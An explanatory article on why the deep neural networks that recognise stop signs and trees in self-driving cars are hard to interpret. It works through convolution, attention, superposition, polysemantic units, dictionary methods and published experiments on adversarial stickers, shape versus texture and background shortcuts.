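# Interpretability limits of deep neural network perception in autonomous vehicles

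## How a self-driving car recognises a stop sign or a tree

Self-driving cars recognise stop signs, trees, pedestrians and other vehicles with deep neural networks. A deep neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants come from training on data, not from a programmer. Waymo's robotaxis, which rely on such networks, have driven more than 200 million miles with no human at the wheel, according to the company's blog post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Yet an engineer can print every number a network computed for one image and still be unable to tell why it reported a stop sign or missed one. Interpretability research tries to explain such decisions, and its progress matters to crash investigators and regulators.

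A self-driving car's perception system turns sensor data into a description of the objects around the car. The planner uses this description to choose the car's path. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025), a survey by two engineers at the robotaxi company Zoox, lists the main perception tasks as detecting objects, assigning every pixel to a category such as road or vegetation, and tracking objects over time. These tasks work together when, for example, a car approaches a junction where a stop sign stands in front of a row of trees.

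### From pixels to features

The camera records the scene as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue. The grid doesn't mark which pixels belong to the sign and which belong to the leaves.

A convolutional neural network, the classic design for images, starts with small grids of numbers called filters. It lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each filter number (a weight) by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products. Suppose each row of a 3-by-3 filter is (-1, 0, 1), and the filter lies across the left edge of a stop sign, with dark leaves on the left and the bright face of the sign on the right. The pixels in the patch's left column are all 50, and those in its right column are all 200. The middle column has a weight of zero, so it adds nothing. Each row gives (-1 × 50) + (1 × 200) = 150, and the three rows add up to 450.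 On the even surface of the sign, where every pixel is 200, the same filter gives 0, so the large number marks a vertical edge.

The network slides the filter over the whole image and writes each result into a new grid, called a feature map. Stanford CS231n's course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the usual next step, a function that replaces every negative number with zero. At the right edge of the sign, where bright gives way to dark, this filter produces -450, which becomes 0, so detecting that edge takes another filter. A layer has many filters and produces one map, or channel, for each. A single neuron or channel is called a unit, and the number it produces for a given input is called its activation.

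Later layers repeat the operation on feature maps instead of pixels. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe a typical progression from edges to small arrangements of edges, then to parts of familiar objects, then to whole objects. For a stop sign, this might mean slanted edges, then corners, then an octagon with letters in it. The area of the image that can influence a unit grows in deeper layers. A unit in the third of three stacked 3-by-3 layers draws on a patch of 7 by 7 pixels. Many networks also shrink their maps between layers by keeping only the largest of every four neighbouring numbers, which enlarges the area further. A unit deep in the network can therefore respond to the sign and the foliage around it together.

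The nine weights of the edge filter are easy to read, but a whole layer is harder. A layer of 3-by-3 filters that takes in 64 channels and puts out 128 has 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights. VGG, an image classifier from 2014, contains such a layer and has 138 million parameters in total, according to Stanford CS231n. The layer is also hard to read because each of its 128 filters mixes all 64 incoming channels, and what those channels respond to depends on the layers before them. A layer can also store more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

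Many current systems use a transformer after the convolutional layers or in place of them. Its central operation is attention, which *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) describes. Each position in a layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The network multiplies the query of one position by the keys of the others to score how well they match, scales the scores so that they sum to 1, and uses them to form a weighted average of the values. In the junction scene, a patch that shows only a grey pole can therefore use information directly from the patch that shows the red face above it. Attention makes inspection harder in one respect, because its weights are computed anew for each picture, whereas a convolutional filter applies the same weights to every picture. The stored parameters alone therefore reveal even less about a particular decision.

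### From features to an object on the road

A detector is a network that turns these features into boxes around objects, each with a class label and a confidence score. It first computes a raw score for each class in every candidate box. Many detectors then raise the number e to the power of each raw score and divide each result by their total, so that the final scores sum to 1. With raw scores of 6 for "stop sign", 2 for "other sign" and 1 for "background", the stop sign gets a confidence score of about 0.98. This score measures how far "stop sign" outscored the other classes. Unless engineers have checked the scores against real outcomes, it does not mean that 98 of every 100 such boxes are correct.

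Detectors usually discard boxes that score below some threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a sign half covered by a branch scores 0.49, the detector discards it, and the planner receives the same description as it would for a junction with no sign. Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, lists this loss of information as one of the weaknesses of planning from detected objects.

A box in a camera image is flat, so the car still has to work out where the object is. On Waymo's cars, lidar measures distances by bouncing laser light off surfaces, and radar measures speed and works through rain and fog. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains how Waymo's software places each object in three-dimensional space by matching lidar measurements to the corresponding camera pixels. The sensors can partly compensate for one another, but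 lidar is best at measuring geometry. It can detect a flat plate on a pole, while the camera provides the colour and lettering. Tesla's cars use neither lidar nor radar and estimate geometry from camera images.

Tracking then links detections from one moment to the next. If a passing van hides the sign for half a second, a tracker can keep it in the description until it reappears. Waymo also gives its cars a detailed map, which it treats as another input alongside the sensors. The map frees computing power for anything new, such as a temporary stop sign. But if the map already contains a sign, a correct stop is weak evidence that the camera network recognised it.

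A stop sign is among the easiest objects on the road to recognise, because its shape, colour and wording follow a standard and it has one meaning. Trees vary far more, and a bare birch in January shares few pixel patterns with a chestnut in June. The car can usually plan its path without identifying a tree, as long as it detects that the trunk fills a space it must not enter. Systems therefore often treat trees as background or as generic obstacles. 42how's *Tesla FSD Occupancy Network Explained* (2022) describes a network that takes the second approach. It extracts features from the camera images, uses attention to combine them into a three-dimensional grid, merges that grid with those from earlier moments, and outputs which parts of space are occupied and how their contents are moving. The network can detect a fallen branch this way even if no one has defined a class for it.

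Misclassifying a tree has different consequences from misclassifying a stop sign. The car still steers around a tree that the network mistakes for a lamp post. If the network mistakes a stop sign for an advertising board, the car still registers an obstacle but misses the instruction to stop.

### Training

All the weights come from training. In the standard procedure, people draw boxes around objects in images and label them. The network starts with random weights and produces its own boxes and labels for the same images. A formula called the loss expresses the error as one number. For labels, the loss is commonly the negative logarithm of the score the network gave the correct class, so a score of 0.98 for a real stop sign gives a loss of 0.02, and a score of 0.10 gives a loss of 2.30. Further terms penalise misplaced boxes.

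An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight - step size × slope of the loss

The computer repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Nobody specifies "red", "octagon" or "leaf". People supply the label and the box, and the network learns whatever features lower the loss. LeCun and colleagues write that the key aspect of deep learning is that its features "are not designed by human engineers".

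Learning to respond to red octagons lowers a network's training loss. If most stop signs in the training images stand in front of greenery, learning to respond to green texture around a red patch may lower it too, and training has no way to favour the feature a person would consider relevant. Elluswamy (2026), Tesla's head of AI, described a similar problem in the conference talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, warning that a network might brake because tree branches are shaking, which correlates with braking in the data but has no bearing on whether the car should brake.

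With newer training methods, people have less direct influence on the features a network learns. Sathyam and Li describe a shift from networks trained for one task on hand-labelled images to foundation models, large networks that first learn from unlabelled data, for example by reconstructing blanked-out parts of an image. Waymo also uses automatic labelling. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's largest models are too big for a car, so it trains smaller "student" models to learn from the large "teacher" models. The features a car's network uses to recognise a stop sign may therefore come as much from another network's outputs as from human labels.

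Older sign recognition used human-readable rules about colour and shape. A simple program keeps the pixels in which red clearly exceeds green and blue, traces the outline of the region they form, and reports a stop sign if the outline has eight roughly equal sides. When it misses a sign, an engineer can step through the rules and find that faded paint failed the colour test, or that a twig across one corner added a ninth side. However, each such exception calls for another rule. In 2012 a convolutional network trained on more than a million labelled images almost halved the error rate in a contest to recognise a thousand classes of object. Bengio and colleagues recall that computer vision researchers then quickly abandoned their hand-engineered methods. The change made recognition much more accurate, but researchers could no longer step through the rules to explain an error.

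### Object lists and end-to-end models

In a modular system, perception passes a readable list of objects to a separate planning component. If the car runs a stop sign, an engineer can check whether the sign was on the list. If it was, the planner is probably at fault; if not, perception or the sensors probably are. An end-to-end model is one network trained to turn sensor data into a driving path, without a fixed list of objects in between.

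Tesla has chosen the end-to-end design. Elluswamy illustrated the scale of the task with seven cameras of five megapixels each and 30 seconds of history. *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (天天值得买, 2026), a Chinese account of the same talk, adds that the cameras record 36 frames per second and that each image is divided into blocks of 5 by 5 pixels. That makes about 1.5 billion blocks; Elluswamy put the total, with other inputs, at roughly two billion. The network has to reduce them to two outputs, the next steering command and the next acceleration. Elluswamy conceded that modules are easier to debug, but argued that they severely limit performance, because fixed interfaces lose information and because many driving choices are hard to write as explicit rules, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or briefly cross into an empty oncoming lane.

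Waymo disagrees, at least about systems that are purely end-to-end. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as the companies taking the end-to-end route, and reports Waymo's claim that purely end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at the scale on which it operates. Both companies are defending products, and neither supports its claim with a published comparison of the two designs on the same roads.

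Their systems are also more alike than the argument suggests. Understanding AI quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not an architecture. Waymo trains its model end to end, so training uses errors in the final driving decision to adjust the perception layers too. But the model still produces explicit objects, their attributes and a road layout as intermediate results, and separate software checks each proposed path before the car follows it. The perception part also outputs embeddings, lists of learned numbers with no assigned meaning. The slides in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) list its output as "Objects, sensor embeddings". Early systems described each vehicle with variables that programmers chose, such as its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that no such set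 of variables is enough for good driving, so the model now learns how to represent each object.

Tesla's network produces readable outputs as well as driving commands. Elluswamy named vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries and explanations in words, and proposed treating them as traces of reasoning, so that if the car does the wrong thing, engineers can look for where the trace went wrong. This is useful for debugging, but it assumes that the action depended on the trace. According to 天天值得买, these readable outputs come from a side branch of the main network. A side branch can correctly output "stop sign" while the braking command depends on something else, such as the car ahead slowing down. The same caution applies less strongly to Waymo, whose decision-making component receives both the object list and the unlabelled embeddings.

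### Opacity and faithful explanation

A network is opaque when people can read every number in it and still not know why it gave an output. Opacity is different from secrecy. Companies keep their weights confidential, but publishing them all would not make the 73,728 numbers of that one layer any easier to understand. Waymo warns of "black box" failures in pure end-to-end systems, where it is hard to understand how decisions come about. An object list helps by showing what the perception network detected, but a learned network computes that list too, so how it gets from pixels to the entry "stop sign" remains just as opaque.

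An explanation of a network's output is faithful if it names what actually caused that output. "The car stopped because it recognised a red octagon" sounds plausible to anyone who knows what stop signs look like, but whether it is faithful depends on what happens inside the network. One way to test it is to alter the octagon, leave the rest of the image unchanged, and see whether the output changes.

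People who ask why a network reported a stop sign may want to know any of the following:

- What did the network output? If the car recorded its detections, the log answers this: a box, a label, a score of 0.98.
- Which part of the input mattered? Answering this takes an experiment or a calculation on the image, for instance covering the sign and then the trees and comparing the scores.
- What did the network represent? This concerns the features inside, and whether any of them corresponds to "octagon", to "red thing on a pole" or to something people have no word for.

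Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Two detectors can both report a stop sign with a score of 0.98, and both scores can drop sharply when someone covers the red face, even though one detector responds to the eight-sided outline and the other to any red patch with white marks in it. They would give identical results on ordinary stop signs but different results on a round red sign with white lettering outside a shop.

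## Why learned features are hard to read

If a network had one unit for "red" and another for "octagon", an engineer could quickly check whether its stop-sign detector responds to any red patch rather than to the octagon. Some units have meanings this clear, but many don't, for several reasons.

### Units with clear meanings

The best-documented examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in one of the network's early layers that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

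Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that these units detect curves. Images computed to activate a unit as strongly as possible contain curves, and so do the photographs that activate it most. Artificial drawings of curves activate it only near the expected orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners don't activate it strongly. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph, one unit stopped responding and the unit for the next orientation became active. Each curve unit receives positive weights from simpler curve units, laid out along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. Units in later layers combine the outputs of curve units to detect circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set weights by hand to follow the same procedure, and *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the resulting units approximate the learned ones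 across a range of radii and orientations.

A later layer contains a car detector, which responds when its patch of the image has wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. A stop-sign detector built in the same way from "red", "octagon" and "lettering" would be just as easy to follow. These circuits are the strongest evidence against the view that learned features are inherently unreadable. Even for curves, though, the researchers did not understand many of the smaller weights and could not rule out that a curve unit occasionally responds to something else. They believed, based on thousands of hours of inspection, that most units, or combinations of units, are understandable, but they acknowledged that many colleagues doubted this.

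### Information spread over many units

In the layer after its car detector, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several units that respond mainly to dogs, and no unit is purely for cars. This is a distributed representation, in which a pattern across many units represents a feature and each unit is part of several patterns.

Researchers describe such a pattern as a direction. The activations of two units are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and a feature is an arrow on that plane. If "red" is (1, 0) and "octagon" is (0, 1), each unit responds to one feature. Rotating both arrows by 45 degrees turns "red" into (0.71, 0.71) and "octagon" into (-0.71, 0.71), so both units respond to both features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this rotation loses no information, because turning the arrows back restores the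 original numbers. But an engineer who looks at one unit at a time sees only mixtures, and has to find the right angle from the data. A layer with hundreds of units has far more directions to search.

### Polysemantic units

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues computed images that activate this unit and found whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts in them, rather than a hidden similarity between cats and cars. Newer models that process images and text together also have such units. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one that responds to donuts and carrots, and *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes one that responds most to squares, circles and the colour pink.

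When a unit responds to several features, a high activation doesn't show which of them was in the image. The ambiguity multiplies from layer to layer. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which an engineer can't examine separately. The mixing may also cause recognition errors. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* proposes that if the same unit responds to "red" and to "square", the model may confuse a red circle with a green square.

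Polysemantic units can arise by rotation, as in the example above, or because the layer stores more features than it has units. They can also arise by chance. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which networks had enough units for every feature, but the random starting weights still put several features on the same unit, and training left them there. They say nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

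Any label based only on the inputs that most activate a unit calls for caution. In a 2021 experiment on a language model, people found a common theme in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated single units. They also found one in 82% of the sets that most activated randomly chosen directions, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences. A convincing theme is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the unit for that purpose. The evidence for curve detectors is stronger because it also includes the network's weights.

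### Superposition

To see how superposition fits extra features into a layer, suppose the layer has two units and stores three features:

- "red" as (1, 0)
- "octagon" as (-0.5, 0.866)
- "foliage" as (-0.5, -0.866)

The three arrows have the same length and point 120 degrees apart. When several features are present, their arrows add up. Neither unit stands for a single feature, because the first rises with red and falls with octagon and foliage, while the second rises with octagon and falls with foliage.

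To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's arrow and adds the products. If only red is present, the reading for red is (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1, which is correct. The reading for octagon is (1 × -0.5) + (0 × 0.866) = -0.5, although no octagon is present. This error is called interference. Here, a function called ReLU removes it by replacing negative numbers with zero.

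| Features present | Activations of the two units | Readings for red, octagon, foliage | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, -0.5, -0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and octagon | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, -1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red, octagon and foliage | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout is exact when only one feature is present. When red and octagon are both present, each reads back as 0.5 instead of 1. When all three features are present, as for a stop sign in front of trees, the activations are the same as for an empty patch. Shi and colleagues analyse the same arrangement and note that no later computation can distinguish these two cases.

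The arrangement works well when features rarely occur together. Suppose each of the three appears independently in 1% of image patches. Only about 1% of the patches with any of these features contain more than one, so the layer recovers about 99% of them exactly. If each feature appeared in half of all patches, 57% of the patches with any feature would contain more than one. Red and octagon are poor candidates for sharing units because they occur together on every stop sign. Cars and dogs seldom fill the same patch, so they are better candidates. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies superposition in realistic data, where features often occur together.

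The ReLU step is essential for fitting in the third feature. A layer that gives red and octagon a unit each and drops foliage has a total squared error of 1 over the three cases in which exactly one feature is present. The three overlapping arrows have a total error of 1.5 without ReLU and 0 with it, so adding the third feature to a purely linear network increases the error. Subtracting a small constant before the ReLU step also removes weak positive interference. Larger layers can fit far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

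*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern version of superposition to work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language models, and Olah and colleagues had already used the name for the car feature among the dog units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) then showed superposition arising in tiny networks trained to squeeze five artificial features through two units and restore them. When the features were often present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, they stored all five, as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks.

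### Tests in vision models

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images and that other systems use to recognise objects, outline them and estimate depth. DINOv2 describes each image patch with 768 activations. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates these activations as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. It used only eight of the dictionary's 32,000 entries, or "concepts", for each patch, but still reproduced more than 88% of the variation in the activations.

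As superposition predicts, the entries spread over many units. The researchers chose the dictionary's size of 32,000 entries, so that number is not a count of the features in DINOv2.

If a layer were packing in as many features as possible, their directions should be nearly perpendicular, and each feature should be active only rarely. In DINOv2, however, many entries clustered together, and some pairs, such as the entries for white shirts and black shirts, pointed in almost opposite directions. Three entries were active across the whole dataset and encoded whether a patch lay at the left, right or bottom of the image. Fel and colleagues therefore suggest, on evidence they call preliminary, that a patch's activations are a sum of mixtures of typical examples, such as rabbit for animals, brown for colours and fluffy for textures. The study gives good support to the claim that features share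 units, but weaker support to the exact geometry of the toy models.

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) starts from the premise that single units in end-to-end driving models mix unrelated features. It applies the same dictionary technique to the layer just before the model scores possible paths. Suppressing dictionary entries associated with errors improved collision avoidance and compliance with traffic lights, among other measures. The units of a driving network can therefore be hard to interpret one by one, even though combinations of them have a describable meaning and affect the path.

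### Features without a human name

The features a network learns need not match any words that people use. InceptionV1 has a family of units that respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. This feature is simple to describe, but few people would have thought to search for it, and the units at first puzzled Olah and colleagues. The researchers eventually concluded that the units help to find the edges of objects, especially in front of a blurred background, and named them high-low frequency detectors. A sharply focused stop sign in front of out-of-focus leaves would likely trigger them.

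Some DINOv2 features describe the whole image. Besides the patches, the network processes four extra positions called registers, which don't correspond to any part of the picture. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of dictionary entries that are active only in these registers. The ones they inspected respond to properties such as lighting, motion blur and lens distortion. If a car's network had features like these, a change in glare could affect its confidence in a stop sign without changing anything an engineer could point to on the sign.

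A feature can also be hard to name because it is continuous. Shi and colleagues describe language models that represent the days of the week or the months around a circle. A dictionary of straight directions tends to break such a shape into many small pieces, so someone who labels the pieces one by one may miss the circle. A vision network could plausibly represent the angle at which a sign faces the camera in a similar way.

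### Features that are active everywhere except on the object

Fel and colleagues also looked at which dictionary entries matter most for classifying images. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, the top three included what they call an "Elsewhere" concept, which roughly means "the object is in this image, but not here". It is active on patches around the animal but not on the animal itself. It stops being active when the animal is removed from the picture, so it isn't a background detector.

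A corresponding feature for stop signs would be active on the leaves, the pole and the road, but not on the red face. It would still depend on the sign, since covering the sign would switch it off while the trees stayed in view. An engineer who saw only where the feature was active would probably conclude, wrongly, that the network relied on trees. A real dependence on trees would remain when the sign was covered. It would be a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes the label true.

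*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) also reports features that aren't tied to one place in the image, and says that the images or patches that activate them most may not explain them. Finding out what such a feature means requires an experiment that changes the image. Neither study tested a car's perception system, so it is not known how common these features are in driving.

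### Same accuracy, different internals

Even a full explanation of one network might not apply to the next. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared 20 pairs of small image networks with different training histories. After 10,000 steps of common training, average accuracy was 98.6% for one network in each pair and 98.5% for the other, but their internal representations still differed measurably. The networks in a pair disagreed on 2.7% of images. Since at least one must be wrong whenever they disagree, and their error rates add up to only 2.9%, they made almost entirely different mistakes. Two versions of a stop-sign detector could likewise have the same test score and miss different signs.

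How much two networks differ internally depends on what was changed between them. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compared models trained to tell bird species apart. The models' concepts had an average similarity of about 0.89 when only the random seed in the last stage of training was changed, and about 0.80 when the earlier training method was changed.

There is also evidence that different networks learn similar features. *Curve Detectors* reports curve-detecting units in every vision model examined in detail, and Olah and colleagues found high-low frequency detectors in four different designs. They called this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns early layers. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) made a broader comparison of 162 trained models. Untrained networks also shared some structure, but it differed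 strongly from the structure trained models shared. The trained models predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out with 43.8% accuracy, compared with 35.2% for untrained networks and 33.3% for guessing.

Similarity measures can overstate or understate how alike two networks are. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis in which two networks with identical features scored as less similar than networks that shared only some, because the measures also depend on how the features are arranged. A low score may therefore exaggerate the difference. If two networks make different mistakes on the same images, that is firmer evidence that they are not interchangeable.

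### Difficulty of scale and difficulty of principle

Some of these obstacles come from scale, so more labour or better automation could reduce them. Others might be impossible to remove even in principle, if what a network computes has no short description in human terms. For vision networks, the evidence for obstacles of scale is much more direct than the evidence for obstacles of principle.

Distributed representations and polysemantic units are mainly problems of scale. A feature that doesn't align with any single unit can still be recovered by finding its direction in activation space, and automated methods can already split some polysemantic units into simpler parts. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) separates a mixed channel into several channels that each respond to one concept. *DUNE* (2026) groups a unit's activations by which units in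 the previous layer drove them, then replaces the unit with one subunit per group. The subunits' activations add up exactly to the original, so the network's behaviour doesn't change. A unit that responds to cat faces and car fronts might split into one subunit driven by whiskers and another driven by shiny metal. Interpreting and testing the thousands of resulting pieces, whether by hand or automatically, is still an enormous task.

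Superposition is also mostly a problem of scale, as long as few features are active at once. When features cancel out completely, as in the third row of the table, neither the engineer nor the rest of the network can recover the information. The network then makes an error that has a short explanation. Unnamed features don't show that learned features are hard to read in principle either. The high-low frequency detectors looked mysterious until someone found a simple description of them, and "Elsewhere" concepts can be described in one sentence.

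Learned features may be hard to read even in principle, and the best argument for this is that a network may have no single correct list of features. Fel and colleagues show that if activations are sums of mixtures, the activations of one layer generally fit many different sets of ingredients. They suggest that attention weights and earlier layers might narrow the choice. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises a similar possibility for language models, that many different decompositions may all be faithful to the network's mechanism. Two engineers could then give different accounts of the same stop-sign detection without either being wrong. This is still a conjecture about trained networks, and even if it is true, each account could still be a good explanation.

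The part that dictionaries leave out could be a more serious obstacle. The DINOv2 dictionary failed to reproduce up to 12% of the variation in the activations. Shi and colleagues report that larger dictionaries reduce this remainder in language models, but the fitted curves level off above zero. That floor is an extrapolation, and it may reflect the method more than the network. A small remainder can still matter, because a component's share of the variation is a poor guide to its effect on the output. In one language-model experiment they describe, a component held only 6 to 7% of the variation in a concept's activations, yet swapping it for another concept's component brought the new concept into the top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping everything else did so in 5%.

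## What stop-sign experiments show about the features networks use

Researchers can also study a network's features without examining its internals, by changing an image and comparing the network's scores before and after. This method works on any system that produces an output, including a car whose maker keeps the weights secret. But the evidence is indirect, because an edit usually changes several things at once. Digitally replacing the trees behind a stop sign also alters the contrast along the sign's edge and may leave a faint seam around it, so a lower score doesn't prove that the network relied on the trees.

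### Stickers on stop signs

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a network err where a person would not. The best-known road examples date from 2018, when Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put printed stickers on stop signs. In one experiment, a classifier labelled a stickered stop sign as a speed limit sign, and in a second, a detector missed the sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues reproduced the second experiment in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) and measured a success rate of 60.5%, compared with the 63.5% they give as the reported rate.

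A driver would see a stop sign with some graffiti on it. The network's output therefore depended on patterns that people disregard, but the experiment doesn't identify them. The stickers may have hidden an edge the network relied on or activated features that lower the score for "stop sign".

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered a general explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label, in new photographs as well as in the training set. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using these patterns. An adversarial example changes them without changing what a person looks at.

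To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people still saw, say, a dog, while an existing network reported a cat. They labelled each altered photograph with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on these pictures, which would look mislabelled to a person. The new network still classified unaltered photographs far better than chance, so the alterations must have carried real information about cats.

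The journal *Distill* published several replies that year. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network but taught a new network nothing useful, which suggests some adversarial examples are errors peculiar to one network. Gabriel Goh found that in one version of the original experiment, features that people would also recognise could account for part of the result. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that both kinds of adversarial example exist. Their experiment supports the claim that networks can use predictive patterns invisible to people, but it doesn't show that every successful sticker exploits such a pattern.

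If the patterns are in the data, networks from different companies will tend to learn the same ones, and one altered sign could fool many cars. If they are quirks of a single network, a sign that fools one car will usually not fool a car that uses a different network.

### Shape and texture

Other experiments test which visible properties a network uses. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly named the shape, while standard convolutional networks mostly named the texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that the share of texture answers is 70 to 80% for networks such as ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. This preference for texture became the standard account of how these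 networks differ from people.

Recent work has found several problems with the test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the "texture" often included pieces of outline and colour from the second object, and that it covered the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the texture from the background while leaving the object unchanged makes networks look more shape-oriented.

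Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, showed the original images to people and found that they often disagreed about which texture they were looking at. Their agreement was 0.29, where 1 is perfect. Another weakness of the usual score is that it is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

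Kim and colleagues built a new test from images that show either a clear shape or a clear texture. They score a network as 1 divided by the rank it gives the correct class, so second place scores 1/2. On a scale where 0.5 means no bias, ResNet-50's bias toward texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one. Two families of large models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, were biased toward shape.

Preferring one cue when shape and texture conflict is also different from relying on that cue in ordinary pictures, where the two agree. To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting pictures into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt smaller shapes too. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting pictures to grey. Twenty people and twelve networks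 then sorted the pictures into 16 everyday categories. The table shows the percentage of normal accuracy that people and some of the networks kept.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
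| CLIP, a transformer trained on images and text | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

On this evidence, the older network relied mainly on small shapes, such as the parts of an object, rather than texture. Better training more than doubled the accuracy the network kept when those shapes were disrupted. CLIP came close to the human results in every column.

However, shuffling 36 pieces may simply destroy more information than smoothing does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. Using a fixed set of hand-designed measurements, they calculated how far apart the categories lie compared with the spread within each category, a ratio they call J. The damage done by an alteration is then:

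damage = 1 - (J for the altered pictures ÷ J for the originals)

A value of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before. When Jiang and colleagues compared blurring with geometric distortion at equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring. They concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found. Transformers generally kept more accuracy than convolutional networks under both alterations.

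The correction is sensible but doesn't settle the matter, because blurring also softens edges. In a check by Jiang and colleagues, a typical blur reduced one measure of edge structure to 57% of its original value. Their networks may therefore have performed worse because the images lost fine edges, which Burgert and colleagues would count as local shape. The two teams also used different alterations, so matching the damage isn't the only difference between their experiments. Both sets of results support a more modest conclusion, that older convolutional networks depend heavily on small-scale detail and that many newer models perform better than older ones when it is removed.

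None of these experiments tested a car's perception system, and the features a network relies on vary with its training data. Burgert and colleagues found that the same type of network relied more on texture when trained on satellite images and more on colour when trained on medical images. A detector trained on road scenes could rely on a different mix. A stop sign has almost no surface texture, so the useful cues on the sign itself are its colour, outline and lettering.

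### Backgrounds

Trees behind a stop sign become a shortcut if the network treats them as evidence for the sign. Some use of surroundings is reasonable, though, and *Context in object detection* (2025), a review, notes that people use the rest of a scene to work out what a partly hidden object is. A red shape half covered by leaves is more likely to be a stop sign at a junction than in a shop window. But a network that uses context might miss a clearly visible sign because its surroundings are unusual, or report one that isn't there because the surroundings are typical.

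Networks can learn a lot from backgrounds alone. *Noise or Signal* (2020) describes classifiers trained on pictures with the main object removed, which still chose the right one of nine classes about 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, compared 32 networks and found that the more powerful ones extracted more information from backgrounds, but were also better at recognising objects after the researchers removed or replaced the background. A network can therefore use the background without needing it. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that newer models, which process images and text, may also rely on background shortcuts, even when the object is absent.

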